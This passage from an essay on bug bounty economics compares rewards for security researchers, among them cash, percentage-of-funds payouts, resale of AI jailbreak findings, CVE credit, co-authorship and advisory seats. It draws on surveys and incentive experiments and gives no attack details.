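Participation has been modest. By October 2023 Detectify had paid out just over $500,000 since 2018 and had more than 400 researchers, or about $1,250 per member over five years. A single module earning the $20,000 in its example would have accounted for 4% of all payouts. In *Secure millions of end users with your next vulnerability finding*, Detectify still promises payment for every hit and reports 2,472 modules. It hasn't published how many researchers joined or left after the fixed payments ended, which would have helped show how the change affected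 participation.

Researchers also depend on Detectify to keep their modules running, because payments continue only while a module is live, according to Detectify's *How Crowdsource works*. The same page still lists a fixed initial payout, which contradicts the 2023 announcement, so researchers should check whether it still applies. Detectify now also competes with its researchers for some of this work. Its AI agent built 450 validated tests in its first six months, and 70% needed no manual changes, according to Detectify's *AI agents building security tests*. The agent concentrates on publicly known flaws, which leaves researchers the harder task of finding new ones.

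### A share of the money at risk

Cryptocurrency projects can often see exactly how much an attacker could steal, because the money sits in programs on a public ledger. Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) describes a proposal to pay finders 10% of the amount at risk, so a flaw that endangered $200 million would earn $20 million. Immunefi, the bounty platform that made the proposal, now requires a rate of at least 10% from projects that want its quality badge and scale their rewards for critical flaws with the amount at risk.

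The gaming company Immutable pays 10% of the funds directly affected by a critical flaw, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million, according to Immunefi's *Immutable* (2025). The reward therefore scales with the funds at risk only between $500,000 and $10 million. Immutable values the funds when the researcher submits the report, so the researcher can work out the reward in advance and doesn't have to wait for the company's sales.

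The $50,000 minimum is meant to stop researchers from delaying a report while deposits grow. If $100,000 is at risk, a 10% reward with no minimum would pay $10,000 now, or $40,000 if the researcher waited for deposits to quadruple. With the minimum, the researcher would earn $50,000 in either case. Once more than $500,000 is at risk, waiting can again increase the reward, although someone else may report the flaw first.

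Someone offered 10% of the money at risk would make more on average by stealing it all if they had more than a 10% chance of keeping it. Many people would still refuse, because theft is wrong and could put them in prison. But the cap weakens the incentive to report a bug when a thief could take the most. With $200 million at risk, Immutable's maximum reward is only 0.5% of that amount.

Rewards for critical flaws were uneven in Immunefi's data on 593 programs from January 2021 to February 2026. Projects paid $107.3 million for these flaws, an average of $114,355 each, but the median reward was $20,000. One $10 million reward made up over 9% of the total. The median is also well below Immutable's minimum, so the typical critical reward probably came from a program with a flat rate or a much lower cap.

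It is hard to tell whether percentage rewards attract researchers. Immunefi has about 60,000 registered researchers and 7,695 confirmed reports, so at most 13% of those researchers have had a report confirmed. It estimates that it receives 92% of the critical cryptocurrency flaws reported through bounty platforms. HackerOne has millions of users but had only six live cryptocurrency programs, and specialists go where the programs are. Immunefi also sells these programs and hasn't separated the effect of percentage rewards from that of large flat ones.

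Few AI flaws can be tied to a comparable sum. If an agent can spend from a customer's account, a company could calculate a reward from the balance or spending limit, but leaked conversations and dangerous answers have no price. Immutable also counts only the first attack if it can pause or upgrade the affected program. An AI company that applied this rule to a hosted agent would count only the losses likely before its staff could intervene, and researchers could reasonably dispute its estimate of how long that would take.

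### Sharing the reward with whoever fixes the flaw

The Internet Bug Bounty splits each reward between the finder and the software project, and the amount does not depend on the finding's later value. It pays for flaws in open-source software, which many companies use and volunteers often maintain. HackerOne (2021) reorganized it around a pool to which many companies contribute. The finder receives 80%, and the project gets 20% toward the cost of repairs.

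The amount depends on the number of sponsors. In examples from the Internet Bug Bounty's slides, 50 sponsors contribute $500 each for a critical flaw, so the finder gets $20,000 and the project $5,000. With ten sponsors, the finder of an equally severe flaw gets $4,000 and the project $1,000. The program, now called the Supply Chain Bounty Program, keeps the same split and lets sponsors reduce their contributions or leave at any time, according to HackerOne's *Supply Chain Bounty Table*. The pool may therefore shrink before the finder can claim, because the project must first fix and disclose the flaw.

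In March 2026 the program stopped accepting new submissions. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research had upset the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them. The pause also ended cash rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, because the volunteer project had no bounty budget of its own (Node.js, *Discontinuing security bug bounties*). Researchers who had specialized in Node.js lost that income because of a decision that neither they nor the project made.

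By the time of the slides, the program had paid $900,000 to more than 300 finders, an average of roughly $3,000 each. HackerOne forecast up to 20% more reports under the new model and told projects to prepare for them. The split makes most sense for open-source AI tools and models, where the people doing the repairs may be unpaid, whereas a company that fixes its own model already pays the engineers who do it.

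### Who earns from the resale of AI findings

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for generative AI, buys attacks on many companies' models and builds products from them. On its sales page, 0DIN calls this process "the engine behind everything we sell." *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025), by the head of 0DIN, describes a scanner that automatically converts validated bounty submissions into tests, and a feed of new attack techniques for security teams. Mozilla has since released a free version of the scanner. It also offers companies a managed edition with nearly 500 tests based on attacks that aren't yet public, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*.

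Finders don't appear to receive any of the income. 0DIN's terms, updated in October 2026, offer a discretionary bounty of up to $15,000, optional public credit and payment within 30 days of a contract, but no share of sales. They also refer to Mozilla's *Websites & Communications Terms of Use* (2016), under which contributors grant a royalty-free license unless a separate agreement applies. 0DIN doesn't publish its contracts with individual researchers, so some could include a revenue share, but there is no public evidence of one.

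This may still be a reasonable bargain for the researcher, who gets paid even if nobody buys the product. A share could easily be worth less than the bounty. Suppose a company sold $1 million of scanner subscriptions a year and divided 10% of that equally among 500 tests. Each test would earn $200 a year. At that rate, it would take more than 12 years to match a $2,500 bounty, the most 0DIN generally pays for a medium-severity finding, and few jailbreaks are likely to stay useful that long.

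HackAI's *Business Model* describes something closer to a revenue share. The cryptocurrency venture plans to collect AI failures, license the data to AI companies and put an unspecified part of the income back into its bounty pool. That money would fund rewards for future contributions, so someone whose finding sold well would benefit from the income only by submitting another.

An AI scanning company could adapt Detectify's method and pay the finder each time a test succeeds against a new customer's system. That would reward useful attacks without anyone having to predict their value. But if 1,000 customers use the same underlying model, one jailbreak might produce 1,000 hits, and the payment would mostly reflect that model's popularity. One change by the model's maker could also end the income at once. Payment per hit also gives the finder a financial reason to want the flaw left unfixed.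 A limit on hits per model and a fixed payment at the start would reduce these problems.

Tracing income to a finding is harder still when the product is a trained filter. 0DIN sells one trained on thousands of attacks, and removing any single attack would probably make little difference to its performance. Equal shares would be easy to calculate, but a researcher who found an original technique would earn no more than one who submitted a minor variation on it.

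No published study appears to have measured whether revenue shares attract more researchers or better reports. Wang and colleagues' results concern posted cash rewards at Google, where researchers didn't have to wait for sales. The nearest experiments on AI are in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, for which Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) paid online participants to provoke harassment from a model. Some participants earned bonuses for harmful replies alone, and others for harmful replies weighted by novelty. The novelty bonus pushed people into new areas but made it harder for them to elicit harassment, which suggests that people respond to what a bonus measures. But the software scored each reply in real time, so the experiments provide little evidence about rewards that depend on a company's income a year later.

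A company could cheaply find out how much researchers value a revenue share by offering each successful researcher a choice between the share and a cash sum, and varying the sum. If most people took ₹10,000 over a share worth up to ₹50,000, the company would know that they valued the share at less than ₹10,000, despite its higher maximum. It still wouldn't know how many researchers had read the offer and decided not to look for bugs.

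## What credit, co-authorship and advisory seats are worth

A researcher who accepts credit instead of cash is also waiting for a later payment, but mostly from someone other than the company. Naming a researcher in a security notice costs the company almost nothing, and the researcher earns money from it only if an employer, a client or another bounty program later treats the notice as evidence of skill. Some researchers also enjoy credit for its own sake, so even a badge that no employer will look at can be worth something to them.

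### What bug hunters say they want

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few independent surveys on this subject. Between May and December 2019, the researchers asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work and condensed the answers into 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The researchers also interviewed 24 people for an average of 43 minutes each.

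The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not be the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". They looked only at whether each person rated one factor above another, and estimated a worth for each factor that fits this formula:

chance that a hunter prefers A to B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

The last column of the table applies the formula to each benefit and reputation.

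| Benefit of bug hunting | Worth | Chance that a hunter prefers it to reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 80% |
| Learning | 0.170 | 78% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 74% |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | 71% |
| Flexible hours and location | 0.095 | 66% |
| Career | 0.091 | 65% |
| Community | 0.071 | 60% |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 56% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 21% |

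Money only just beat learning, which a hunter would prefer to money 47% of the time. Reputation came second to last. Hunters seem to treat it mostly as a means to better work, since they cared more about some of the things it leads to. Career ranked well above it, and among the features of bounty platforms, invitations to private programs had a worth of 0.107, against 0.043 for the reputation systems that help hunters get them. Five interviewees said that their reputation brought them private invitations, and nine said that companies may not take a report seriously if its author has no reputation.

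The sample may have affected this result. The team messaged 586 hunters who had published a bug report in the first half of 2020 and accepted Twitter messages from strangers. Most of the 159 responses probably came from this group. These hunters already had some public credit, so one more credit may have been worth less to them than to a beginner. But people who publish their reports may also be keener on publicity than most. The survey also missed anyone who had wanted to start bug hunting but never managed to.

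Akgul and colleagues combined hunters' reasons for leaving programs and the difficulties they face into one list because the answers overlapped so much. Slow or missing replies ranked first, with a worth of 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity rating, at 0.120. Limits on publishing findings scored only 0.041. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees remembered disagreeing with a company's assessment of a bug. A company with little money should therefore probably spend it on answering reports before it creates a hall of fame.

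### What newer surveys add

In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), which draws on more than 2,000 survey responses, 74% of hackers gave financial gain as a reason for hacking, 52% chose opportunities and 51% chose new experiences. Recognition got 29% and "clout/street cred" got 5%. Those two answers mean nearly the same thing, so the gap between them reflects wording more than motives. "Opportunities" is also vague enough to include jobs, invitations and interesting targets, all of which a good reputation can bring.

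The same survey found that 85% thought reporting a critical vulnerability was more important than making money from it. Hackers can believe this and still hack for money, but it is also the answer that makes them look best to Bugcrowd's customers. Akgul and colleagues note that the platforms' surveys appear to be marketing and that nobody has independently verified them. HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), for example, says that most hackers do it for more than the money.

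HackerOne's next report, *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), ranked learning as the top motive at 85%, ahead of money at 76%, fun at 65% and career advancement at 62%. Among people who reported flaws to programs that don't pay, 79% did it to learn and 57% to build their reputation on the platform. Reputation ranked low in the independent survey, but the 57% covers only people who had already decided to do without cash, which may explain the difference. Their motives are the relevant ones for the 16% of AI companies that Piao and colleagues found accepting reports without paying for them.

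HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) surveyed more than 1,820 researchers and found that the share who worked on AI systems had risen from 9% to 19% in a year. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties, according to Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). That suggests bounty size still influences which bugs researchers pursue as their tools change. But all these figures describe bug hunters in general. Many people who study jailbreaks work at universities, where publications count for more, so they may well rank cash and credit differently.

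### Why a weak response to pay doesn't reveal motives

Sridhar and Ng found that the number of reports barely responds to bounties, and concluded that hackers work largely for things other than money, such as experience and reputation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of findable flaws also limits the number of reports. Suppose ten people who care only about money find all four of a product's findable flaws each month, at $500 each. If the company doubles the bounty, they still find four, so the elasticity is zero.

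Scarce skill has the same effect. If only 20 people can find a type of flaw and all of them already work as much as they can, higher pay won't produce more reports until other people learn how, which could take a while. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, told Sridhar and Ng that hackers need at least two or three years to earn a high-caliber reputation. Their regression links each month's reports to bounties in the same month, so it would miss people who started training because pay rose. It also lacks data on severity, which could hide a response to pay.

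Wang and colleagues' results from Google are hard to explain by motives alone. Reports of flaws in the most important products rose sharply with higher pay, while reports of severe flaws rose only slightly. For motives to explain this, researchers would have to care a lot about money when choosing a product and very little when choosing an attack. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may already be finding nearly all the easy bugs they can but have more room to look for valuable ones.

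A more direct test of recognition, also using Sridhar and Ng's data, gives little support to the idea that fame draws researchers in. Finding a bug in a famous company's product brings more publicity, so researchers who want publicity should favor famous companies. Yet a company at the 75th percentile of Twitter followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. The test isn't decisive, since famous companies may have fewer easy flaws left and the follower counts come from a single date.

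HackerOne also examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before the cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell in 73% of the programs, and the average decline was 22%. Taken at face value, that implies an elasticity of up to 1.1, several times Sridhar and Ng's estimate.

The comparison has no control group, and some of the decline would have happened anyway. At the rate of slowdown that Maillart and colleagues estimated, a program that cut its bounties on its first anniversary would have received about 9% fewer reports in the following 12 weeks even without the cut. Companies may also cut bounties after an unusually busy period has used up the budget, and reports would then have fallen anyway. For critical flaws, HackerOne writes that reports fell by half, but a label beside the text says that half of the programs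 saw a fall. Williams gives the second version, a much weaker claim, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, a summary on HackerOne's site.

Pay cuts, raises and surveys can show that money matters, but measuring how much work recognition brings in requires varying the recognition while keeping pay the same.

### An award with no money attached

In a field experiment published in 2017, the economist Jana Gallus took about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia who had done useful work and chose at random which of them would receive a public award. The award was a badge and a mention on an official page. It came with no money, and since most editors use pseudonyms, it was no help in getting a job either. Editors who received it were about 20% more likely to be active the next month, and the effect lasted for the following year.

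The award's recipients were chosen at random, so differences in talent or enthusiasm can't explain the result. This is good evidence that recognition can keep volunteers working even when it has no financial value.

About a quarter of Bugcrowd's newcomers stayed for a year. Even if the effect carried over fully to bug bounties, a 20% increase in retention would keep only about five or six more of every 100.

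Recognition may affect bug hunters differently for several reasons. Wikipedia editors see their work appear almost at once, while most bounty submissions earn nothing. Editors also don't expect payment, whereas a bug hunter who gets a badge instead of a bounty may feel cheated. The award surprised people who had already contributed, so the experiment measured whether recognition keeps contributors. It didn't test whether promising recognition attracts new ones, which is what an AI company relies on when it advertises public credit to recruit researchers.

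A bounty program could run its own version cheaply. It could randomly pick half of the newcomers who submitted a valid duplicate, thank them publicly with their permission, and count how many in each half submit another valid report within six months. Nobody would lose a bounty, and the company would learn whether public thanks encourages the people it currently disappoints most often to report again.

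### Named thanks

A line of thanks on a company's website is the easiest form of credit to give. It takes a few minutes to write, and the main drawback for the company is admitting that the flaw existed. Beginners probably value it most, because a credit from a well-known company gives them some evidence of skill when they have no other.

Credit is evidence of skill only if skilled people are much more likely to have it than unskilled ones. Suppose 10% of the applicants for a security job are skilled, and 60% of the skilled applicants and 5% of the others have a credit from a well-known company. An applicant with a credit then has a 57% chance of being skilled. If AI tools let half of the unskilled applicants earn a credit, that chance falls to 12%, barely above the 10% for an applicant picked at random.

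A company can slow this decline by stating what the researcher found, how severe it was and when they reported it. It can also let the researcher publish a detailed account once the flaw is fixed, so that employers can judge the work. Eighteen of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they learned from published reports, and hunters ranked the ability to read them third among the features of bounty platforms. Since learning ranked far above reputation, a published report may do more to attract other researchers than to reward its author.

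Companies can also acknowledge the second person to find a flaw. Four interviewees said that when a company marked their report as a duplicate, seeing the original report reassured them that the company wasn't lying, even though they received no reward. Sharing the original takes the company little effort, although it may have to ask the first finder for permission.

### Points and leaderboards

Bounty platforms give researchers points for valid reports and rank them on public leaderboards. The French platform YesWeHack (2026) also has a hall of fame for its most productive researchers, but very few of its about 130,000 researchers will ever appear there. For everyone else, the practical value of a good record is access to programs. Only 9% of YesWeHack's programs are public, and companies choose whom to invite to the rest.

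A record of valid reports has become more useful to researchers as programs try to keep out bad reports. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Help Net Security in November 2026 that programs were limiting submissions according to researchers' track records and setting up private access tiers. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a simple limit of this kind. The project received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its security team could handle, and began to require a Signal score of at least 1.0. Signal is the average number of reputation points a researcher has earned per report.

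HackerOne gives 7 points for a fixed flaw and −5 for an invalid report, so a researcher with only these two kinds of report on record needs at least half of them to be valid to average 1.0 or more. Someone whose first report fails has a score of −5, and one success at another program raises the average to exactly 1.0. Since February 2026, newcomers with no score have had to contact the Node.js team through a chat group before reporting.

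These rules turn reputation into something close to income, because researchers who have it can compete for bounties that others can't. They also make it harder for beginners to earn a reputation. An AI company that copies these rules could easily shut out an academic who has studied jailbreaks for years but never used a bounty platform, so it would need to accept other evidence, such as publications.

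Employers learn less about a person from rankings once software does much of the work. Williams reports that HackerOne received more than 1,100 submissions from automated bug-finding agents, that nearly half were valid, and that the platform changed its leaderboard to include teams and automated contributors. A company that only wants flaws fixed may not mind who or what found them, but an employer needs to know whether a high rank came from skill or from a large budget for running agents. Listing automated contributors separately would help.

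### CVE entries and the gap for AI safety findings

An entry in the CVE catalog of known vulnerabilities is easier to verify than most other forms of credit. It has a permanent number, anyone can look it up, and it can name the finder. Only authorized organizations can issue the numbers. YesWeHack recently became one of them, and OpenAI issues them for its own products. CVE numbers are less useful as evidence when people just count them, because a minor flaw and a disastrous one each get one number.

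OpenAI's CVE policy, dated November 2025, treats researchers very differently depending on what they find.

| Finding | CVE number | Named credit |
|---|---|---|
| Important, exploitable flaw in software that OpenAI distributes | Generally yes | On request |
| Flaw on OpenAI's own servers | Generally no | On request, if OpenAI publishes an advisory or release notes |
| Jailbreak, hallucination or policy bypass | Outside the policy | Not promised |

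OpenAI's policy directs model safety findings to other reporting channels. OpenAI could still credit researchers there, but this policy doesn't commit it to doing so. Somebody who spends months on a universal jailbreak may therefore have nothing to show an employer, particularly if the program requires confidentiality, even though finding an important flaw in a desktop app can earn a permanent public record.

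The gap extends to other AI findings. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that some reporting routes are invitation-only and that many AI programs exclude problems such as bias and misinformation. Some of the earliest AI bounties covered bias, which gave those findings a route to public credit that many current programs don't offer. Twitter ran one in 2021 on how its software cropped images, and the organization Queer in AI later ran another on bias against queer people.

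Simply giving jailbreaks CVE numbers would be awkward. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in specific versions of a product so that users know whether they need to update, but a hosted model can change without its users doing anything.

A company could instead publish a dated record for each confirmed jailbreak, naming the finder, the model, the type of harm and the success rate, but leaving out the prompt. An employer could check the record, and an attacker would learn little from it. The company would have to decide when two jailbreaks are different enough for two records, but a program that pays for jailbreaks must decide that anyway.

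### A name on the paper

Co-authorship suits academics and students best, because universities and research labs consider publications when they hire and promote. It can also suit AI findings better than ordinary software flaws. Few journals would publish a report of a broken permission check, but a new way around a model's safeguards, or a large collection of successful attacks, can be a research result.

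Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models, combined cash prizes with co-authorship on a large scale. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI asked experts for questions that the best models couldn't answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the final test had 2,500 questions.

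There were only 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions earned no cash. The pool averages $200 a question, which is not much for work that may take an expert several hours, so authorship plausibly mattered. But contributors didn't know whether they would win, and many may have been hoping for $5,000. Others may have wanted to see an AI model fail in their own field.

The organizers offered everyone both cash and authorship, so the turnout can't show how many contributors each reward attracted. To measure that, they would have needed to randomly assign potential contributors to four groups and offer one cash, one authorship, one both and one neither. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people invited to each group, 10 contributed when offered neither reward and 24 when offered both. The two rewards would have added 14 contributors, but any split of those 14 between cash and authorship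 would fit these figures. Comparing the group offered only authorship with the group offered neither would show how many contributors authorship adds on its own.

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests for language models published in 2022, is a rough earlier comparison. It offered contributors authorship but no prize pool, and had about 450 authors. So authorship, along with interest in the work, can attract hundreds of people without cash prizes. Writing a whole test takes far more work than writing a question, and interest in AI had grown enormously in the meantime, so the difference between 450 and 1,000 can't simply be attributed to the prize money.

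Both projects also collected exam material, which their organizers wanted to publish. An AI company, however, may want to keep a jailbreak secret, in which case it can't promise a paper. It could publish the method after fixing the model, but if the fix is partial, attackers could build on the published method. A researcher who accepts co-authorship as payment should therefore ask for a publication date, or for the right to publish alone if the company misses it.

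Co-authorship becomes less valuable as the author list grows, because a reader who sees 1,000 names can't tell who wrote one question and who designed the project. A public statement of what each person contributed would fix much of this. The company mainly has to spend staff time writing the paper and settling disputes over who belongs on it. This adds little work for a lab that was going to publish anyway, but a startup with no research staff might find it cheaper to pay cash.

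### An advisory seat

An advisory seat can mean regular access to the people who make decisions, or just a title on a website. The title may help a consultant win clients. A researcher who cares about AI safety may value the access much more, since they could use it to influence how a company tests or releases a model.

The company can give advisers influence by consulting them before it makes a decision, showing them the relevant test results, and answering their recommendations in writing. Advisers have more influence if they can also publish their disagreements. A seat without any of these is mostly a title, and people outside the company usually can't tell whether a seat carries influence. The title itself means little if the company appoints every successful researcher.

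An advisory seat can cost a researcher more than it brings in. Five hours of meetings and reading a month, at $100 an hour, comes to $6,000 a year of unpaid work. An adviser who sees internal information may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement and stop claiming bounties from the company. For someone who earns $10,000 a year from those bounties, the seat would cost $16,000 a year. A fee would offset part of that cost, but it would also give the adviser a reason not to annoy the company.

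Advisory seats aren't among the 54 factors in Akgul and colleagues' survey, so its rankings don't show how many researchers would want one. A company that offers seats could measure their influence by recording its plans before each meeting and checking afterward what changed. Counting the recommendations it adopted would be less informative, because advisers can raise that number by recommending what the company already wants.

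A company that mainly wants to keep good researchers may not need an advisory board. Bugcrowd's report advises companies to build lasting relationships with people who do good work and to give them more access over time. Early access to a new model is worth more than a title to most people who live off bounties, because it raises their chance of finding a flaw first.

### A route to a job

Credit can be valuable even if it only slightly improves a researcher's chance of getting a job, because a job is usually worth far more than any bounty. Suppose a public credit raises a student's chance of getting a security job this year from 20% to 25%, and the job pays $20,000 more than the student's next best option. The credit is then worth about $1,000 in the first year alone. For a professional who already has such a job, it may be worth almost nothing.

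In Bugcrowd's survey, 48% of respondents said hacking had helped them get a job, but this doesn't show that public credit made the difference. Hacking also builds skills and contacts, which might have been enough to get the job without credit. Eight of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they had made contacts who helped their careers.

Private programs make it harder for researchers to use their findings to get work. A researcher may find 50 flaws under a confidentiality agreement and have no way to prove it. With the researcher's consent, the company can confirm the number and severity of the flaws to employers without describing them, at almost no cost.

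A company can also offer researchers a chance at a job, for example by guaranteeing an interview to anyone who reports two severe flaws in a year. An interview takes a few hours of staff time, and the company will already have seen the candidate's work. The promise is worth little if the company has no openings or can't hire in the researcher's country. India, Bangladesh and Egypt top Bugcrowd's list of bug hunters' home countries, so a San Francisco lab that offers job opportunities instead of cash should say whether it sponsors visas or hires remotely.

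## Combining small payments with recognition

A company that can't afford large bounties can offer public credit and add a small payment. On the simplest view the two rewards add up, so a researcher who values a credit at $50 will search a little harder for the credit plus $10. Crowding-out theory says that the offer of money also weakens the motives people already had:

total motivation = enjoyment and recognition + payment − crowding out

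If the $10 offer makes the credit feel worth only $30, the whole package is worth $40, which is less than the credit was worth alone, so the company gets less work despite paying. A payment backfires only when this crowding out exceeds the payment, so small payments are the risky ones.

The theory began with a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which students played with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid half of them for each solution. In the third, he paid no one, and the students he had paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than those he had never paid. Deci thought the paid students had come to see money as their reason for playing.

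A small payment may also change what people think a task is worth. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the payment rule as a signal about the purpose of the activity. A researcher who gets no payment for a bug report can think of it as a favor or a professional courtesy, but one who gets $10 may conclude that the company values the work at $10.

Payment may crowd out the value of public credit for a bug less than the value of thanks for a good deed. Blood donors look less generous if they are paid, but credit for a bug shows skill, which payment doesn't call into question. A large bounty may well impress an employer.

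### Pay enough or don't pay at all

The best-known evidence that small payments can backfire comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). In the first of two experiments, 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels, about $17, to take a 50-question IQ-style test. Three of the four groups of 40 also earned money for each correct answer. In the second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door, and two of the three groups of 30 pairs were promised a commission.

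| | No extra payment | Very small payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel), 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1% commission) | 219 (10% commission) |

The charity experiment is closer to a bounty program that offers credit. The organizers told the students that they would publish how much each pair had collected, so the commission came on top of public recognition. With a 1% commission, the average pair collected 36% less than the average unpaid pair and earned about 44 cents. Pairs offered a 10% commission collected no more than pairs offered recognition alone.

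The evidence for harm is weaker than the title suggests. The working paper, *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), reports that chance alone would produce drops this large about 9% of the time in the test and 10% in the collection. Much of the difference came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the very small payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the unpaid students. Without these students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, too close to tell apart. Nine pairs on the 1% commission collected nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs. But the ten best pairs on the 1% commission also collected less than the ten best unpaid pairs (316 shekels against 439), so the small payment may have discouraged some keen students too.

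In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalyzed the test scores and agreed that the low-paid students may have felt insulted. They also found that ability seemed to matter more than pay. The best and worst students in the well-paid groups were 34 answers apart, while changing the payment changed the median score by at most 13. For a bounty program, reaching skilled people therefore matters more than fine-tuning a small payment.

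Managers may not foresee that a small payment can lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn a shekel per correct answer and could give a tenth of it to the test taker. Forty-six chose to pay, although the unpaid group had done better.

### Evidence against a general rule

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tested whether very small payments crowd out other motivation. They paid 9,861 online workers $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers with no performance pay averaged 1,521 points. An extra cent per 1,000 points, which came to a cent or two for most people, raised the average to 1,883, close to the 1,893 predicted by a model with no crowding out. The 208 academics who forecast the results had expected crowding out to reduce effort by about 12%.

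Comparing workers with one another, or telling them that the task mattered, raised effort by 15–21%, slightly less than the tiny payment did. But no group got the payment together with either of these, so we can't tell whether the effects add together. Pressing keys is also dull work that these people do for money, so there was little enjoyment for a payment to crowd out. Bug hunters who search partly for fun could react differently.

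Open-source software is closer to bug hunting, because skilled people often work on it unpaid and in public. In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) combined 41 studies of contributors to open-source and related projects, such as citizen science. They found no sign that money crowded out enjoyment, but the studies mostly surveyed current contributors and would miss anyone who had already left because of the money. Reputation was associated with more effort mainly on platforms that display it through points, ranks or badges, so a company's badges may do little if nobody sees them.

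A broader review suggests that payment often has little effect in either direction. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers and corrected for journals' preference for striking results. The average effect of pay was close to zero in field experiments and small in the laboratory. The experiments measured outcomes ranging from school grades to blood donation, so an average near zero could hide gains in some settings and losses in others. Most also measured how hard participants worked, whereas a bounty has to attract participants in the first place.

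Blasco, Jung and colleagues (2017) found in *Incentives for Public Goods Inside Organizations* that offering a prize for ideas to improve an organization increased the number of submissions without lowering their quality.

Stopping a payment may be riskier than never offering one. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, studied 39 people hired by a startup for $18 an hour to sign up customers at a street festival. For one hour, 20 earned an extra $5 per sign-up. They outperformed the others during that hour but eventually fell behind them after it ended. In a survey, some said they had lost motivation, though a minority said they had gained it. The two groups worked on different blocks and the sample was tiny, but a company planning a short bonus campaign should at least check whether bug reports fall below their old level afterward.

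Together, these studies make it unlikely that small payments usually do harm. They do not show whether a small payment offends skilled people who know what other companies pay for the same work.

### Yahoo's T-shirts

In 2013, the Swiss security company High-Tech Bridge reported four serious flaws to Yahoo, including three that could have let attackers take over any Yahoo email account, according to Bitdefender's *Yahoo dumps t shirt bounties for serious cash*. Yahoo offered rewards of $12.50, as a voucher for a T-shirt from its own store.

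The reward wasn't official policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Yahoo Swap Bug Bounty Tshirt for $15,000* (2013) reported that Ramses Martinez, who ran the security team, had started sending T-shirts as a personal thank-you and had bought some with his own money. When researchers told him they already had the shirt, he switched to gift cards. He also sent an official letter of thanks, which Softpedia's *It was an informal thank you from a Yahoo employee* called much more useful to researchers than the shirt.

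After the story made the news, Martinez received a lot of angry email. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, one person called $12.50 "outright insulting". Benji (2013) replied that nobody was making researchers help for free. A critic quoted by Tech Monitor pointed out that Google appealed to researchers' egos with a public hall of fame but also paid much more.

Yahoo announced cash rewards of $150 to $15,000 within days, and promised to respond to reports and fix bugs faster. The new policy was due by October 31 and also covered reports made since July 1. Martinez said his team was already finishing it when the complaints arrived, according to IT Pro's *Yahoo rushes in reworked security bug bounty programme* (2013). By July 2015 the program had paid out more than $1 million, the equivalent of over 80,000 T-shirts according to Graham Cluley's *Yahoo pays out equivalent of 80,000+ t-shirts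 to bug finders*.

The Yahoo episode shows that a token reward can embarrass a company. It doesn't show that the shirts reduced the number of reports, because Yahoo published no comparable counts from before and after. The stated price probably caused much of the embarrassment, since a T-shirt can pass for a kind gesture but a $12.50 voucher invites comparison with the value of every Yahoo mailbox.

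### CygnusAlpha's ladder

CygnusAlpha, the small company with the 2% revenue share, combines recognition with small payments. Each reward level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Finding | What the level adds |
|---|---|
| Low severity | Place in a hall of fame, co-authored case study, LinkedIn recommendation |
| Medium | "Security Research Partner" badge, early access to new features, merchandise |
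| High or critical | Featured blog post or white paper, webinar talk, gift card for ₹5,000–10,000 (about $50–105) |
| Novel | Named collaboration on a research paper, seat on the advisory board, revenue share |

There is also an annual award for the researcher who does most to advance the field. CygnusAlpha reports no results, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have responded or what they found.

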